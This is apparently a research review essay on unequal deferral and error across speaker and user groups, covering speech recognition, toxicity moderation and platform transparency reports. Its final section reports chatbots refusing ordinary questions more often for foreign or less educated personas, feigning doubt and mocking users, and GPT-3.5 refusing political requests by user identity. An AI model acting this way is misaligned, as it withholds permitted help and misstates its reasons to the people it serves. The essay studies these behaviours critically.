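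Dialect seems to matter more than race. In Rochester, New York, where the Black speakers used few features of African American English, the median error rate was 20%, close to the 15% and 18% at the two sites with white speakers. In Princeville, North Carolina, where the Black speakers used about four times as many of these features, it was 38%. An audit that recorded only race would average these two places together. The Black and white speakers also came from separate interview projects, so differences between the recordings could have contributed to the gap between the two groups. *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* (Li, Cohen and Pakhomov, 2024) examines this kind of confounding.

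### Gaps that remain in newer systems

Newer systems make far fewer errors, but some speakers have benefited more than others. Ginjala and colleagues tested nine freely downloadable models. The first two columns of results below are for Americans who all read the same prompts, and the other three are for volunteers who recorded themselves reading various sentences.

| Model | White | Black | US accent | Indian accent | African accent |
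|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large (no language model) | 26.3% | 41.6% | 16.4% | 25.2% | 23.3% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% | 7.5% | 19.0% | 13.0% |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 7.6% | 12.1% | 10.6% | 12.9% | 16.1% |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 4.9% | 11.7% | 5.8% | 7.2% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.8% | 7.8% | 8.0% |

All nine models had a higher error rate for Black speakers than for any of the other six ethnic groups. Whisper-large-v3 had the lowest ratio of Black to white error rates, while Qwen3's error rate was three times as high for Black speakers as for white speakers. A Black speaker would still get a better transcript from Qwen3 than from Whisper-large-v3, so the ratio alone is a poor guide to choosing a system.

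In the dataset behind the first two columns, Whisper-large-v3 unexpectedly made more than twice as many errors on native English speakers as on native Mandarin speakers. Ginjala and colleagues attribute this to the mix of ethnic groups among the English speakers. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) uses the same dataset to show how leaving out such variables can lead to wrong conclusions.

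In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) tested five speech recognition models on 10,036 utterances from 223 African American speakers. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy", raised the error rate for the utterance. Shortening the end of a word, as in "tes" for "test", mainly affected that word. When a speaker did both, the effects added up but did not multiply. Larger or better-trained versions of the models made fewer errors overall but did not consistently shrink either effect.

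*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) looked for progress over time in 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025. On each of eight collections of recordings, it compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap in error rate ranged from 9 percentage points, between southern British and Irish English, to 26 points, between mainstream American and Vietnamese-accented English. The gap shrank significantly on only two of the eight collections, and on one of those it grew again with the latest releases.

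Their most dramatic figure, a 65-point rise in the error rate on one collection for speakers of English with a Nkore accent, from Uganda, comes from comparing a version of Whisper with a later system, Meta's MMS. The developers of MMS wanted to cover many more languages, and no customer would have received the change as an update. It may be more revealing that only 12 of the 61 evaluations reported by the systems' developers included accents at all, because a developer who doesn't test an accent won't notice when a new model gets worse at it.

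Live voice assistants show a smaller gap of the same kind. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) measured the share of spoken questions that two of them got wrong, rather than their word error rate. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 got 6.2% of questions wrong when they were asked in a General American accent and 11.9% when they were asked in a Mandarin accent. Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live got 5.4% and 10.2% wrong. For both assistants, the error rates for Indian and Spanish accents fell in between.

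The largest differences come from speech impairments. In *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, Alsayegh and Masood (2025) tested eight commercial services on speech from eight people with dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used for speaking. Word error rates were 0.9–7.6% for mild dysarthria, 17.7–31.6% for moderate and 51.8–68.8% for severe. Only four of the speakers had severe dysarthria, and their average error rates ranged from 49% to 78%, so the category only roughly predicts how well the services will work for any one person. For many of these people, voice control is the most practical way to use a computer, or the only one.

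### Sentences nobody said

Some transcripts contain whole sentences that were never in the recording. In one case the speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", and Whisper produced a version of that, then added the start of a recipe with softened butter in a large mixing bowl. When researchers ran the same recording again a few weeks later, they got a different recipe, with egg wash.

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper on speech from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and from a control group. They transcribed 13,140 short segments twice, in April and May 2023, then picked out those where the two transcripts differed and ran longer than what the person had said, and checked these by hand. Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% from the control group. After the researchers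 matched the groups on age, education and other characteristics, the rates were 1.8% and 1.1%. These are probably underestimates, because the method misses invented text that was the same in both transcripts.

Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something harmful. These transcripts described violence the speaker hadn't mentioned, made up names, relationships or illnesses, or thanked viewers for watching. Readers can often correct an ordinary error, such as "orchestra violence" for "orchestra violins", but not an invented sentence, which is fluent and shows no sign of a mistake.

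These are the clearest confident errors in speech recognition, in the sense that Whisper returned them as finished text and nobody had a reason to check. The study doesn't give confidence scores, so we don't know whether a threshold would have caught them. *RAS* suggests that readable errors may make human reviewers less vigilant, so some might get past a person too.

Pauses are part of the reason transcripts contain invented text. Koenecke and colleagues found that 41% of an average recording from a person with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% in the control group, and that a larger silent share made invented text more likely. Within each group, however, the difference was small. Among people with aphasia, the silent share averaged 42.4% in recordings that led to invented text and 40.6% in the rest, and in the control group it averaged 16.2% and 15.4%. A safeguard that sent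 recordings with more than, say, 30% silence to a typist would therefore be much better at picking out people with aphasia than at picking out bad transcripts. If it sent every segment from people with aphasia, the typist would listen to about 58 for each one with invented text.

That might still be worth it for a medical record. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites an Associated Press investigation which found that a tool built on Whisper had transcribed over seven million doctor visits.

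Whisper improved during 2023. In December, Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 segments for which its transcripts had contained invented text, and only 12 still did. Nine of those 12 came from people with aphasia, who had supplied about half of the 187. The update may have helped the control group more, though 12 cases are too few to be sure. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI transcribed the same 187 segments without inventing any text. This comparison favors the other services, because the researchers had chosen the segments for Whisper's failures, and another system might fail on different ones.

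Mei and colleagues repeated the comparison with longer segments, transcribed in October 2023. They confirmed 56 inventions, all by Whisper, and 53 of them came from people with aphasia. That is at least 1.2% of the aphasia segments and 0.2% of the control segments, a much wider gap than in the earlier study. The rate of ordinary errors across the six services they tested averaged 7% for the control group, 12% for people with the mildest type of aphasia and 31% for those with the most severe. Whisper ranked third for the mildest type and last for the most severe, so a customer who chose a service by its average error rate could pick the wrong one for people with the most severe aphasia.

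Later tests show that Whisper-large-v3 also adds words that speakers never said when it transcribes people without aphasia. In Ginjala and colleagues' test, it inserted 495 words into 511 recordings of Indian-accented speech. Most were repeated phrases or small grammatical words, but about 46 changed the meaning, as when "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens". The inserted words equalled 9.6% of the words spoken with an Indian accent, compared with 1.0% for a US accent. The medium-sized Whisper model inserted only 1.5% for the Indian accent. All five models built on large language models stayed below 3.1%.

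Adding silence to the recordings made the gaps between accents less predictable. When the researchers added pauses equal to a quarter of each recording's length, the smallest Whisper model's error rate for African accents rose to 4.2 times its previous level, while the rate for Canadian accents barely changed. With much longer pauses, Whisper-large-v3 got better on Indian accents but four times worse on accents from England. An organisation that tests only clean recordings could therefore be wrong about which group is worst off.

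Developers can reduce the problem. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) tested Whisper-large-v3 on sounds that contained no speech. The model wrote text for 86.9% of them, and for 27.3% after the researchers adjusted its internal activity. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), a modified version of Whisper, invented no harmful text on the aphasia recordings that had caused problems before. It repeated itself on ten of them, which its developers fixed by deleting any word shorter than a twentieth of a second.

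### Confidence and non-answers by group

No published study appears to compare how reliable transcription confidence is across groups of speakers. The nearest evidence comes from other uses of speech. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) reviews work on speaker verification, which checks whether speakers are who they claim to be. For under-represented accents, calibration got much worse even when the system could still tell speakers apart. If scores for these accents are too low, a shared cut-off rejects more genuine customers who have them. The survey also reports that calibration varies between demographic groups when models predict depression and anxiety from speech.

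Transcription confidence varies with things other than accuracy. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) found that it changes with the speaker's emotion, the length of the utterance and the model. This could matter on a phone line, where a caller saying a sentence for the third time may well sound angry, but that would need testing.

No study appears to report deferral rates by speaker group, though a few mention non-answers in passing. Alsayegh and Masood report 14 utterances that came back empty. All were from people with severe dysarthria, and all involved two Deepgram services. The other six services returned some text for every utterance, though on average more than half the words were wrong. Alsayegh and Masood don't explain the empty results, which may have been technical failures rather than responses to low confidence.

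Mei and colleagues found in early trials that the default version of Microsoft's service stopped transcribing during the long pauses typical of aphasia. They switched to another version, which was sensible for measuring accuracy, but their published error rates therefore leave out a failure that customers using the default would encounter. *Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* (2026) gives examples of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refusing to transcribe part or all of a recording. These studies treated non-answers as an obstacle to measuring error rates, but they are the main result for anyone who wants to know which speakers get sent to a human.

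### Repeating, adapting and giving up

Asking a speaker to try again costs a company much less than paying an agent or a typist. The speaker spends time and effort on the repeat, and is often irritated by it. Mojarad and Tang cite a 2021 study by Mengesha and colleagues, in which African Americans said that recognition errors made them feel "othered" and that the technology seemed not to be made for them. They changed the way they spoke to get their words recognized.

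This adaptation can hide the problem from the company. If people put on a different accent for the machine, its logs will show fewer errors and rejections than their normal speech would cause, and won't record the effort of speaking that way.

Alsayegh and Masood point out that many people with dysarthria can't adapt at all and have to give up on voice control. However, Mei and colleagues surveyed seven people with aphasia from a support group, and five of them used speech recognition often or frequently. Five of the seven said it worked moderately well, one said very well and one said not well at all. This group can't represent everyone with aphasia, and people who had given up on the technology may have been less likely to take part.

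None of these studies measured how many times people have to repeat themselves, and this can't be calculated from the rejection rate for single utterances alone. Suppose a phone line rejects 20% of utterances and transfers a caller to an agent after three rejections in a row. If the rejections are random, caused by a passing lorry for example, only 0.8% of callers are transferred. If the same fifth of callers are rejected every time because of how they speak, 20% are transferred. Dialects and speech impairments persist between attempts, so the real figure for the affected groups is probably closer to the second case.

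### What an auditor would need

Most companies that run a voice service could probably collect the missing data. For each utterance, an auditor would need:

- the recording, the transcript, the confidence scores and the threshold in force at the time;
- what happened next, including empty results and refusals as well as requests to repeat, transfers and human transcription;
- a code that links attempts by the same person, with the time until they succeeded or gave up;
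- the speaker's own description of their dialect, first language and any speech impairment, given with consent;
- the length of pauses and the level of background noise.

The first three items are enough to calculate an overall deferral rate, and the fourth allows a comparison between groups. Finding confident errors also requires people to transcribe a random sample of the utterances that the system accepted. The sample has to be large, because if invented text appears in 1.5% of a group's transcripts, 1,000 of them will contain only about 15 cases. The auditor should also have a second person check some of the human transcripts, in case typists make more mistakes with some dialects than with others.

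The number of speakers matters as much as the number of recordings. *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* (2021) simulated two groups with 5,000 utterances each. When the utterances came from only a few speakers, an ordinary statistical test often showed a difference between the groups when there was none, because one or two unusual voices could shift a group's average. A method that allowed for differences between individual speakers kept false alarms to about 5%. The same problem would affect deferral rates, since one person the system never understands can generate dozens of rejections in a week.

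## Tests on online comments, and platforms' own figures

The right answer is harder to establish for online comments than for transcription, because people often disagree about whether a comment is toxic. Most of the tests below use Civil Comments, a collection of about 1.8 million comments from news sites that records what share of raters called each one toxic. Researchers usually count a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters did.

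### Leave it up, remove it or ask a person

A typical moderation system gives each comment a toxicity score and compares it with two thresholds. It removes comments above the upper one, leaves up those below the lower one, and sends everything in between to a moderator. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, puts a price on each choice. For a comment with probability p of being toxic, the main test used these expected costs:

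- leaving it up: 5 × p
- removing it: 1 × (1 − p)
- sending it to a person: 0.5

With these penalties, the expected penalty is lowest if the system leaves a comment up when p is below 10%, removes it when p is above 50%, and asks a person in between. The middle band is centred on 30% rather than 50% because the penalty for missing a toxic comment is five times that for a wrongful removal.

The band also depends on the cost assigned to a moderator's time. If a review costs 0.7 instead of 0.5, the band shrinks to 14–30%. The system then removes a comment with a 40% score without human review, although 60% of such comments are harmless if the scores are calibrated. A shortage of moderators can therefore lead to more wrongful removals by raising the cost of review, even if the model stays the same.

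Waiting for a moderator's decision also harms someone. If the platform hides the comment in the meantime, its author loses the chance to join the conversation. If the comment stays visible, the people it attacks are exposed to it for longer.

### Comments about a group and comments by its members

Civil Comments labels the groups a comment mentions, but not the groups its author belongs to. A comment that mentions Muslims could come from a Muslim or from someone who wants Muslims deported. Tests on this dataset therefore measure how a system treats comments about a group, and only indirectly how it treats the group's members.

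The two kinds of error also harm different people. Removing a harmless comment about Muslims harms its author, who may or may not be Muslim, while leaving up a toxic one harms Muslims. Evidence about authors has to come from elsewhere, mainly from research on dialects and languages.

### What abstention did for comments that mention a group

The most detailed test of abstention on comments is *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*. Mokshit Surana drew 200,000 examples from Civil Comments and used 160,000 of them to train DistilBERT, a small language model, in three ways: standard training, reweighting (which makes comments from rare groups count for more) and group-robust training. Surana tested each version on 20,000 other comments, withholding the predictions in which the model was least confident.

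With standard training, the overall error rate fell from 5.35% to 0.75% when the system decided only 70% of comments. The last four columns show how many percentage points higher the error rate was for comments that mention a group than for comments that mention none.

| Comments decided | Overall error | White people | Muslims | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.35% | +19.9 | +9.3 | +3.6 | +5.1 |
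| 90% | 2.41% | +13.1 | +2.2 | +2.0 | +0.9 |
| 80% | 1.26% | +13.5 | +0.8 | +1.1 | −0.2 |
| 70% | 0.75% | +11.4 | +3.7 | +0.1 | −0.3 |

Abstention cut the overall error rate by 86%, but only by about half for comments mentioning white people, from roughly 24% to 12%. The paper's text gives this group's error as 14% or more at every level, which doesn't quite fit the 11.4-point gap in the last row. For comments mentioning Muslims, the gap nearly closed at 80% and then widened again.

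The groups are small, ranging from 83 test comments that mention Jewish people to 566 that mention women, with 276 for white people and 247 for Muslims. A handful of comments can therefore move these figures by a point or more.

Surana reports errors, not deferral rates, but if the table is right, the reopened gap for Muslims implies that a stricter threshold sent comments about Muslims to review at a much higher rate than other comments. Of every 100 comments mentioning Muslims that the system still decided at the 80% level, at most about two were wrong. Raising a shared threshold can remove errors but can't add any, so at most about two errors remained at the 70% level. At least 3.7% of the remaining comments were wrong at that level, which means no more than about 56 of the 100 were left. The system must therefore have deferred at least 44 of the 100, compared with only one in eight of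 all the comments it had still been deciding.

Nearly all of the errors that remained after deferral were probably toxic comments that the model confidently passed as harmless, although Surana attributes them to harmless comments that it confidently flagged. The comments that the system deferred between the 80% and 70% levels had an error rate of about 4.8%. Since the model was well calibrated overall, its confidence in them was probably around 95%, so the threshold at the 70% level must have been about that high or higher. Yet only 0.5% of harmless comments mentioning white people scored above 90%, so few of the remaining errors could have been harmless comments. In that case, the errors mainly harm the people the comments target, not the people who wrote them.

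### Calibration in small groups

Across all comments, the standard model's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 1.3 percentage points. The difference was larger within each group, from 3.9 points for comments mentioning women to 14.4 points for those mentioning Jewish people. Surana calls this a hidden fairness violation.

Some of the difference in calibration between groups is probably due to small samples. Surana sorted the predictions into 15 bins by confidence and compared confidence with accuracy in each. With 83 comments, each bin holds about six on average. If the model is 80% confident about six comments, and is right 80% of the time at that confidence, the observed accuracy will still be off by about 13 points on average, by chance alone. These errors don't cancel out across bins, because the measure ignores their direction. The results fit this explanation, since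 the three smallest groups had the three worst figures and the three largest had the three best. Hu (2026) pooled seven collections of test items in *Safety-Flag*, a benchmark for AI moderators, to reduce this bias.

Small samples can't explain what reweighting did. It raised the calibration gap between comments mentioning white people and comments mentioning no group from 7.7 points to 23.2. Reweighting and group-robust training did both make the models better at ranking harmless comments about a group below toxic comments that mention none, which is the usual test of fairness for toxicity scores. But they also pushed some harmless comments to very high scores:

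| Harmless comments that mention | Above 90%, standard training | Above 90%, reweighting | Above 90%, group-robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 0.5% | 10.4% | 9.3% |
| Muslims | 0.5% | 5.4% | 4.0% |
| Gay or lesbian people | 0.0% | 6.4% | 3.2% |

A platform that automatically removes everything above 90% would take down about one in ten harmless comments about white people after either kind of fairness training, and almost none after standard training. No moderator would see them first. Surana still considers reweighting the more defensible choice, but that's hard to accept for a platform that removes comments automatically.

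### Why group-robust training helped in one study and failed in another

Surana found that deferral stopped working after group-robust training, and the overall error rate rose as the system deferred more comments. Jones and colleagues, whose five datasets included Civil Comments, had found that the same method improved abstention. Both studies measured confidence by the probability of the model's own answer, so the confidence measure can't explain the conflicting results, but the studies differ in several other ways.

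| | Jones and colleagues | Surana |
|---|---|---|
| Training comments | 269,038 | 160,000 |
| Groups | Four: toxic or not, with or without a mention of Christianity | At least 18: toxic or not, by group mentioned |
| Smallest groups | 2,446 comments | Probably under 400 in several cases |
| Model | BERT | DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT |
| Version tested | The one with the best accuracy for the worst-served group | The one after two passes through the data |
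| Accuracy before abstention | Much more equal than with standard training | White gap slightly larger (20.5 points instead of 19.9) |

The last row matters most because it shows that the method didn't equalize accuracy for the worst-served group in Surana's run, so one of the conditions for Jones and colleagues' result was not met.

The way the method updates its weights may explain this. For each batch of comments, the method multiplies each group's weight by an amount that grows with that group's loss. Surana's batches held 16 comments, and about 91% of comments mention none of the groups, so most groups were missing from any given batch and their weights could not grow. At the end of training, comments that mention no group still had 83% of the total weight, so the method had barely shifted away from the majority.

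That explains why the gap didn't close, but not why deferral increased the overall error. Surana attributes the increase to poor calibration, as the model's confidence was off by an average of 13.4 points. Poor calibration can't explain it by itself, because a system that defers the least confident cases uses only the order of the scores. In Hu's benchmark, the best-calibrated of the five ranked models gained the least from sending the half of cases it was least confident about to review, and a model with much worse calibration gained the most.

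A shift in the scores could do it, though. Suppose training makes a model rate everything as more toxic than it is, and it scores 100 comments as follows:

- 20 comments score 5%, and practically none are toxic.
- 60 score 40%, and 3 are toxic.
- 20 score 80%, and 5 are toxic.

The model calls the last 20 toxic and everything else harmless, so it gets 15 + 3 = 18 comments wrong. The scores are in the right order, since comments with higher scores are more often toxic. But the 60 comments at 40% are closest to the middle, so the system defers those first. The remaining 40 comments include 15 errors, which raises the error rate from 18% to 37.5%. If somebody shifted all the scores back down before deferring, the 20 highest-scoring comments would go to review first, and only 3 of the other 80 would be wrong.

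Two of Surana's results fit this explanation, which is still an untested guess. Compared with standard training, group-robust training raised the scores of 68–76% of harmless comments in the groups examined. Temperature scaling, the standard repair, made no difference. It stretches or squeezes scores around 50%, so it can't undo a shift in one direction.

Disputed labels may also play a part. Even in Jones and colleagues' test, two of the four Civil Comments groups improved only slowly as the model abstained more, despite group-robust training. When Jones and colleagues removed the comments that 50–60% of raters had called toxic, which Surana's test kept, the groups behaved much like those in the other datasets.

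The two studies probably don't contradict each other. Surana's result is good evidence that group-robust training is easy to get wrong when there are many small groups, but weak evidence that it can't work with abstention. Running Jones and colleagues' settings on Surana's groups would be an easy way to test whether it can.

### Which comments a moderator should see

A platform with few moderators has to choose which comments to show them. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) compared two rules for choosing in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*. One sends moderators the comments with the highest toxicity scores, which was the common practice, and the other sends those with scores closest to 50%. They trained their models on discussions between Wikipedia editors and also applied them to Civil Comments, since platforms often have to use models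 on text unlike their training data.

If moderators are always right, the accuracy of the whole system is

model accuracy + share reviewed × share of reviewed comments that the model had wrong.

If a model is right on 96% of comments, and moderators review 5% of comments and find that the model got 40% of those wrong, the combined accuracy is 98%. Sending moderators the comments the model was uncertain about gave better overall results at every level of review that Kivlichan and colleagues tried. It raised the share of reviewed comments that the model had got wrong by more than 30 percentage points. On the Wikipedia comments, changing the rule for choosing which comments to review helped more than changing the model.

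The moderators were simulated and never made mistakes, so the real gain is likely smaller. The rules also protect different people. Under the older rule, moderators review the highest-scoring comments, which helps the people who post comments because it checks removals. Reviewing the uncertain comments instead catches wrongful removals and missed abuse more evenly, but moderators never see a harmless comment with a score of 99%. The older rule could be better for a group with many such comments. Kivlichan and colleagues suggest combining the rules on platforms where only a moderator can remove something.

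Having a person review uncertain comments also reduces errors with newer models. Hu tested six general-purpose language models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Sending a person the half that each model was least confident about lowered the error rate on the rest for all six. The rate fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B but was still 24.7% for OLMo-2-7B. Hu doesn't break the results down by group or dialect, so the results don't show whose comments make up the uncertain half.

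Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, train a second model to predict when a language model's moderation decision is wrong. It uses several signals, including whether the language model's output flags missing evidence or an unclear policy. Unclear policies then go to the people who write the rules, which could help a group whose speech those writers had not considered. The system measures the cost of an error as the revenue the company expects to lose when customers leave, so it assigns no cost to a wrongful removal if the author stays on the platform.

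A model's confidence can also fail to identify the comments that people most disagree about. Yadav tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 comments from Civil Comments and found almost no relationship between its confidence and how evenly the raters were split. When the model gave a comment a 97% chance of being toxic, on average only 49% of raters agreed. A three-band system using these scores would remove many disputed comments automatically. Yadav warns that this could hide satire, coded language and reclaimed slurs (insults that members of a group use among themselves) from the moderators who should judge them. The dataset doesn't label any of these, so the warning rests on disagreement among raters, some of whom may have made mistakes.

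Yadav found a partial remedy by asking the model six narrower questions, such as whether the comment is a threat or an insult, and measuring how uncertain its answers were across them. This measure picked out disputed comments fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.46 for ordinary confidence, but it was hardly better than guessing on comments from another platform.

It was also no better than random choice at reducing the platform's costs. Under the costs given earlier, a comment that half the raters call toxic costs 0.5 either to remove or to review, so the platform gains nothing by having a person review it, though someone who used a reclaimed slur might gain a lot from the review.

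### Dialect

The best-known evidence about authors is a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues of hate-speech datasets made from tweets. Models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English or by people who described themselves as African American. Part of the problem was the raters, who were less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them it was probably in African American English.

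In later work, Kivlichan and colleagues point out that models can rely too much on dialect and particular words, and could then make confident mistakes about reclaimed words or comments that argue against hate. They tried a training method that others have used to reduce bias, and it made the models' uncertainty a worse guide to their errors. They didn't measure this effect separately for any dialect.

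No study appears to report deferral rates by dialect. If a dialect raises toxicity scores, some harmless comments written in it would move from the "leave up" band into review, and others from review into automatic removal. The share that goes to moderators could stay the same while wrongful removals increase, so the deferral rate alone might not reveal the problem.

If raters misread a dialect and the model learns to agree with them, the model will look accurate and well calibrated in any test that treats their labels as the truth. Sending comments in that dialect to a moderator helps only if the moderator reads them better than the raters did, which depends on whom the platform employs.

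### Moderators and error rates by language

The European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on how online platforms operate, requires very large platforms to publish moderation figures twice a year, and the first reports in a common format were due in early 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). Platforms must also break down the accuracy of automated moderation by language and describe their moderators' language skills. Checkstep's *User languages and the Digital Services Act* notes an exception for violations found only in an image, which don't count towards a language's accuracy.

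In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Drecksler (2026), in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*. It had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from the 6,354 it reported for the first half of 2024. Even with the larger 2024 staff, it had no moderators dedicated to Maltese, according to Kroet (2024), in *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*.

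Other platforms rely much less on automation, at least for some content. Proactive automated tools accounted for 0.87% of Snapchat's hate-speech enforcement in the EU, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Snapchat's hate speech moderation report* (2026).

TikTok's later checks found that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were correct, according to Global Dating Insights. If that rate also held in the first half of 2026, about 2.3 million automated removals were wrong. The overall rate could also hide a much lower rate in a language with few speakers.

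Moderation errors in smaller languages are a realistic worry. *Think Outside the Data* (2025) draws on interviews with 22 experts on Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua, which have millions of speakers but few resources for training models, and describes moderation errors in these languages as typically high. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares six companies and finds that, on the smaller platforms, millions of EU users have no moderator for their national language. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic get far fewer moderators than English for the same amount of content.

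Platforms say little about whether their thresholds differ between regions, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported one well-known case in October 2023. Meta normally hid comments when its system was at least 80% certain that they were hostile, the paper reported. After the Hamas attack on Israel that month, Meta lowered the threshold to 40% in parts of the Middle East and then to 25% for the Palestinian territories. If the scores were calibrated, three out of four comments that only just reached the 25% threshold were not hostile.

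The European Commission counts 165 million appeals to platforms under the Act, 30% of which led to a reversal. That rate is compatible with an accuracy of 97.6%, since people probably appeal mostly when they think the platform is wrong. But appealing puts the work on the person who suffered the error, and it doesn't help anyone who can't follow the process in their own language.

### What the figures reveal about waiting

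TikTok's 94.1% covers only posts that it removed, and doesn't mean that it deferred the other 5.9% to people. To calculate a deferral rate, an outsider would also need the number of posts that moderators reviewed and left up, and the number still in the queue.

The reports include some response times. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* lists median response times to orders from authorities and the time platforms take to deal with notices from users. Both times start when somebody contacts the platform, so they don't include how long a comment waits after the platform's own model sends it to a moderator. A median also doesn't show how long the slowest cases take.

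The Act also created a public database in which platforms must explain each moderation decision. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) analysed 630 million entries from eight platforms for the second half of 2025. The median delay between a decision and its entry in the database was 30.9 days for X and 17.6 days for TikTok. This delay is easy to confuse with the user's wait for a decision, which came earlier and isn't shown in the entries. All eight platforms also had missing or inconsistent data.

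Outsiders also can't sort the database by language, because platforms don't have to record the language of the content, as *Trading nuance for scale* points out. The same analysis finds that automated moderation tends to be faster and more uniform, while manual moderation more often applies to a particular territory. Some of the people who wait longer for a manual decision may therefore get one that fits local circumstances better.

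Moderator numbers are a poor substitute for data on waiting times. Suppose two languages have the same number of moderators, but one receives 10% more posts for review. In the simple queue described earlier, posts in that language can wait ten times as long on average if the moderators are already close to their limit.

In some languages the review queue may be so long that most posts never reach a person. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimates, from the staff numbers Twitter reported for August to October 2023, that moderators could review about 25% of hateful tweets in German and 1% in Spanish. These estimates describe capacity a few years ago, and Twitter, now X, has changed a great deal since. At those rates, if both languages had the same threshold, a hateful German tweet would be about 25 times as likely as a Spanish one to get human review.

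## Chatbots that decline to answer some users more than others

When a chatbot declines to answer a question, usually nobody takes over, whereas a post in a moderation queue may eventually reach a person. The user must spend time rephrasing the question or looking elsewhere, or go without an answer.

The harm of getting no answer from a chatbot depends on who is asking. Suppose a wrong answer about a tax form does 10 units of harm. For someone who can call an accountant, getting no answer might do 1 unit of harm, so the chatbot should answer only if its chance of error is below 10%. For someone with nobody else to ask, getting no answer might do 4 units of harm, so the chatbot should answer if its chance of error is below 40%. A chatbot that applies the 10% limit to everyone is too cautious for the second person.

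### Doubt and safety

A chatbot can decline because it has no reliable answer or because its safety training leads it to refuse. Only the first is abstention based on uncertainty, as with the confidence thresholds discussed so far. For safety reasons, a model should refuse to explain how to make a bomb even if it could do so accurately. Better data about a subject should reduce abstention based on uncertainty, but it won't change a safety refusal.

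Models are not very good at declining to answer when in doubt. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested this on 20 datasets of questions, including some that rest on false assumptions or lack necessary information. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o and o1, struggled on most of the datasets and scored only a little better than much smaller models.

Making a model more cautious in general can also make it abstain needlessly. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that strengthened a pattern of internal activity linked to abstention. On questions that were subjective, ambiguous or about fast-changing facts, abstention rose from 0–44% to 88–98%. On small talk, where there was no reason to abstain, it rose from 8–14% to 64–90%.

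### The same question from different users

In the usual experiment, researchers send a chatbot the same question several times and change only the information about the user. One version might start with a short biography, another might be in a dialect or a different language, and a control version contains only the question. The researchers then count the right answers, wrong answers and refusals. Because the question stays the same, a difference in these counts can't be due to some users asking harder questions.

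*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) reports this experiment on three models that are now old. It used 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams, and counted a refusal whenever the model chose none of the options.

| User | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
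| No biography | 3.61% | 0.19% | 1.95% |
| American, highly educated | 3.32% | 0.05% | 1.16% |
| American, less educated | 3.01% | 0.02% | 1.55% |
| Foreign, highly educated | 3.77% | 0.02% | 0.60% |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9% | 0.03% | 1.83% |

Only Claude refused some users much more often than others, and only when their biographies combined a foreign origin with little schooling. One such user was "Alexei", who comes from a Russian village, fishes, repairs old cars and writes imperfect English.

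Claude refused for several reasons. It treated an exam question about the heat from nuclear bombs as a request for dangerous information. It declined a question about ovulation partly because the topic was unrelated to the user's hobbies. In other cases it professed doubt, saying the question seemed outside the user's life experience, but it gave other users the right answer, so it wasn't really in doubt about the facts. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also found condescending or mocking language in 44% of the responses they reviewed for less educated users, compared with under 1% for highly educated users.

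Llama 3 also gave some users more wrong answers. On the science questions, it was right 88.7% of the time with no biography, but only 74–77% of the time with six biographies of less educated users. It refused so rarely that most of this drop must have come from wrong answers. The drop doesn't always follow education, though. With another set of biographies, Llama 3 did about as badly for a highly educated American (67%) as for a less educated Iranian (66%).

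Another early study, *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024), focused on safety refusals. It sent more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5, also an old model, after introductions that described the user's politics, age, gender, ethnicity or favourite American football team. GPT-3.5 refused requests for a conservative position 44% of the time for conservatives and 76% for liberals. It refused requests for a liberal position 68% of the time for conservatives and 40% for liberals. A liberal preparing for a debate would therefore have had trouble getting the other side's arguments.

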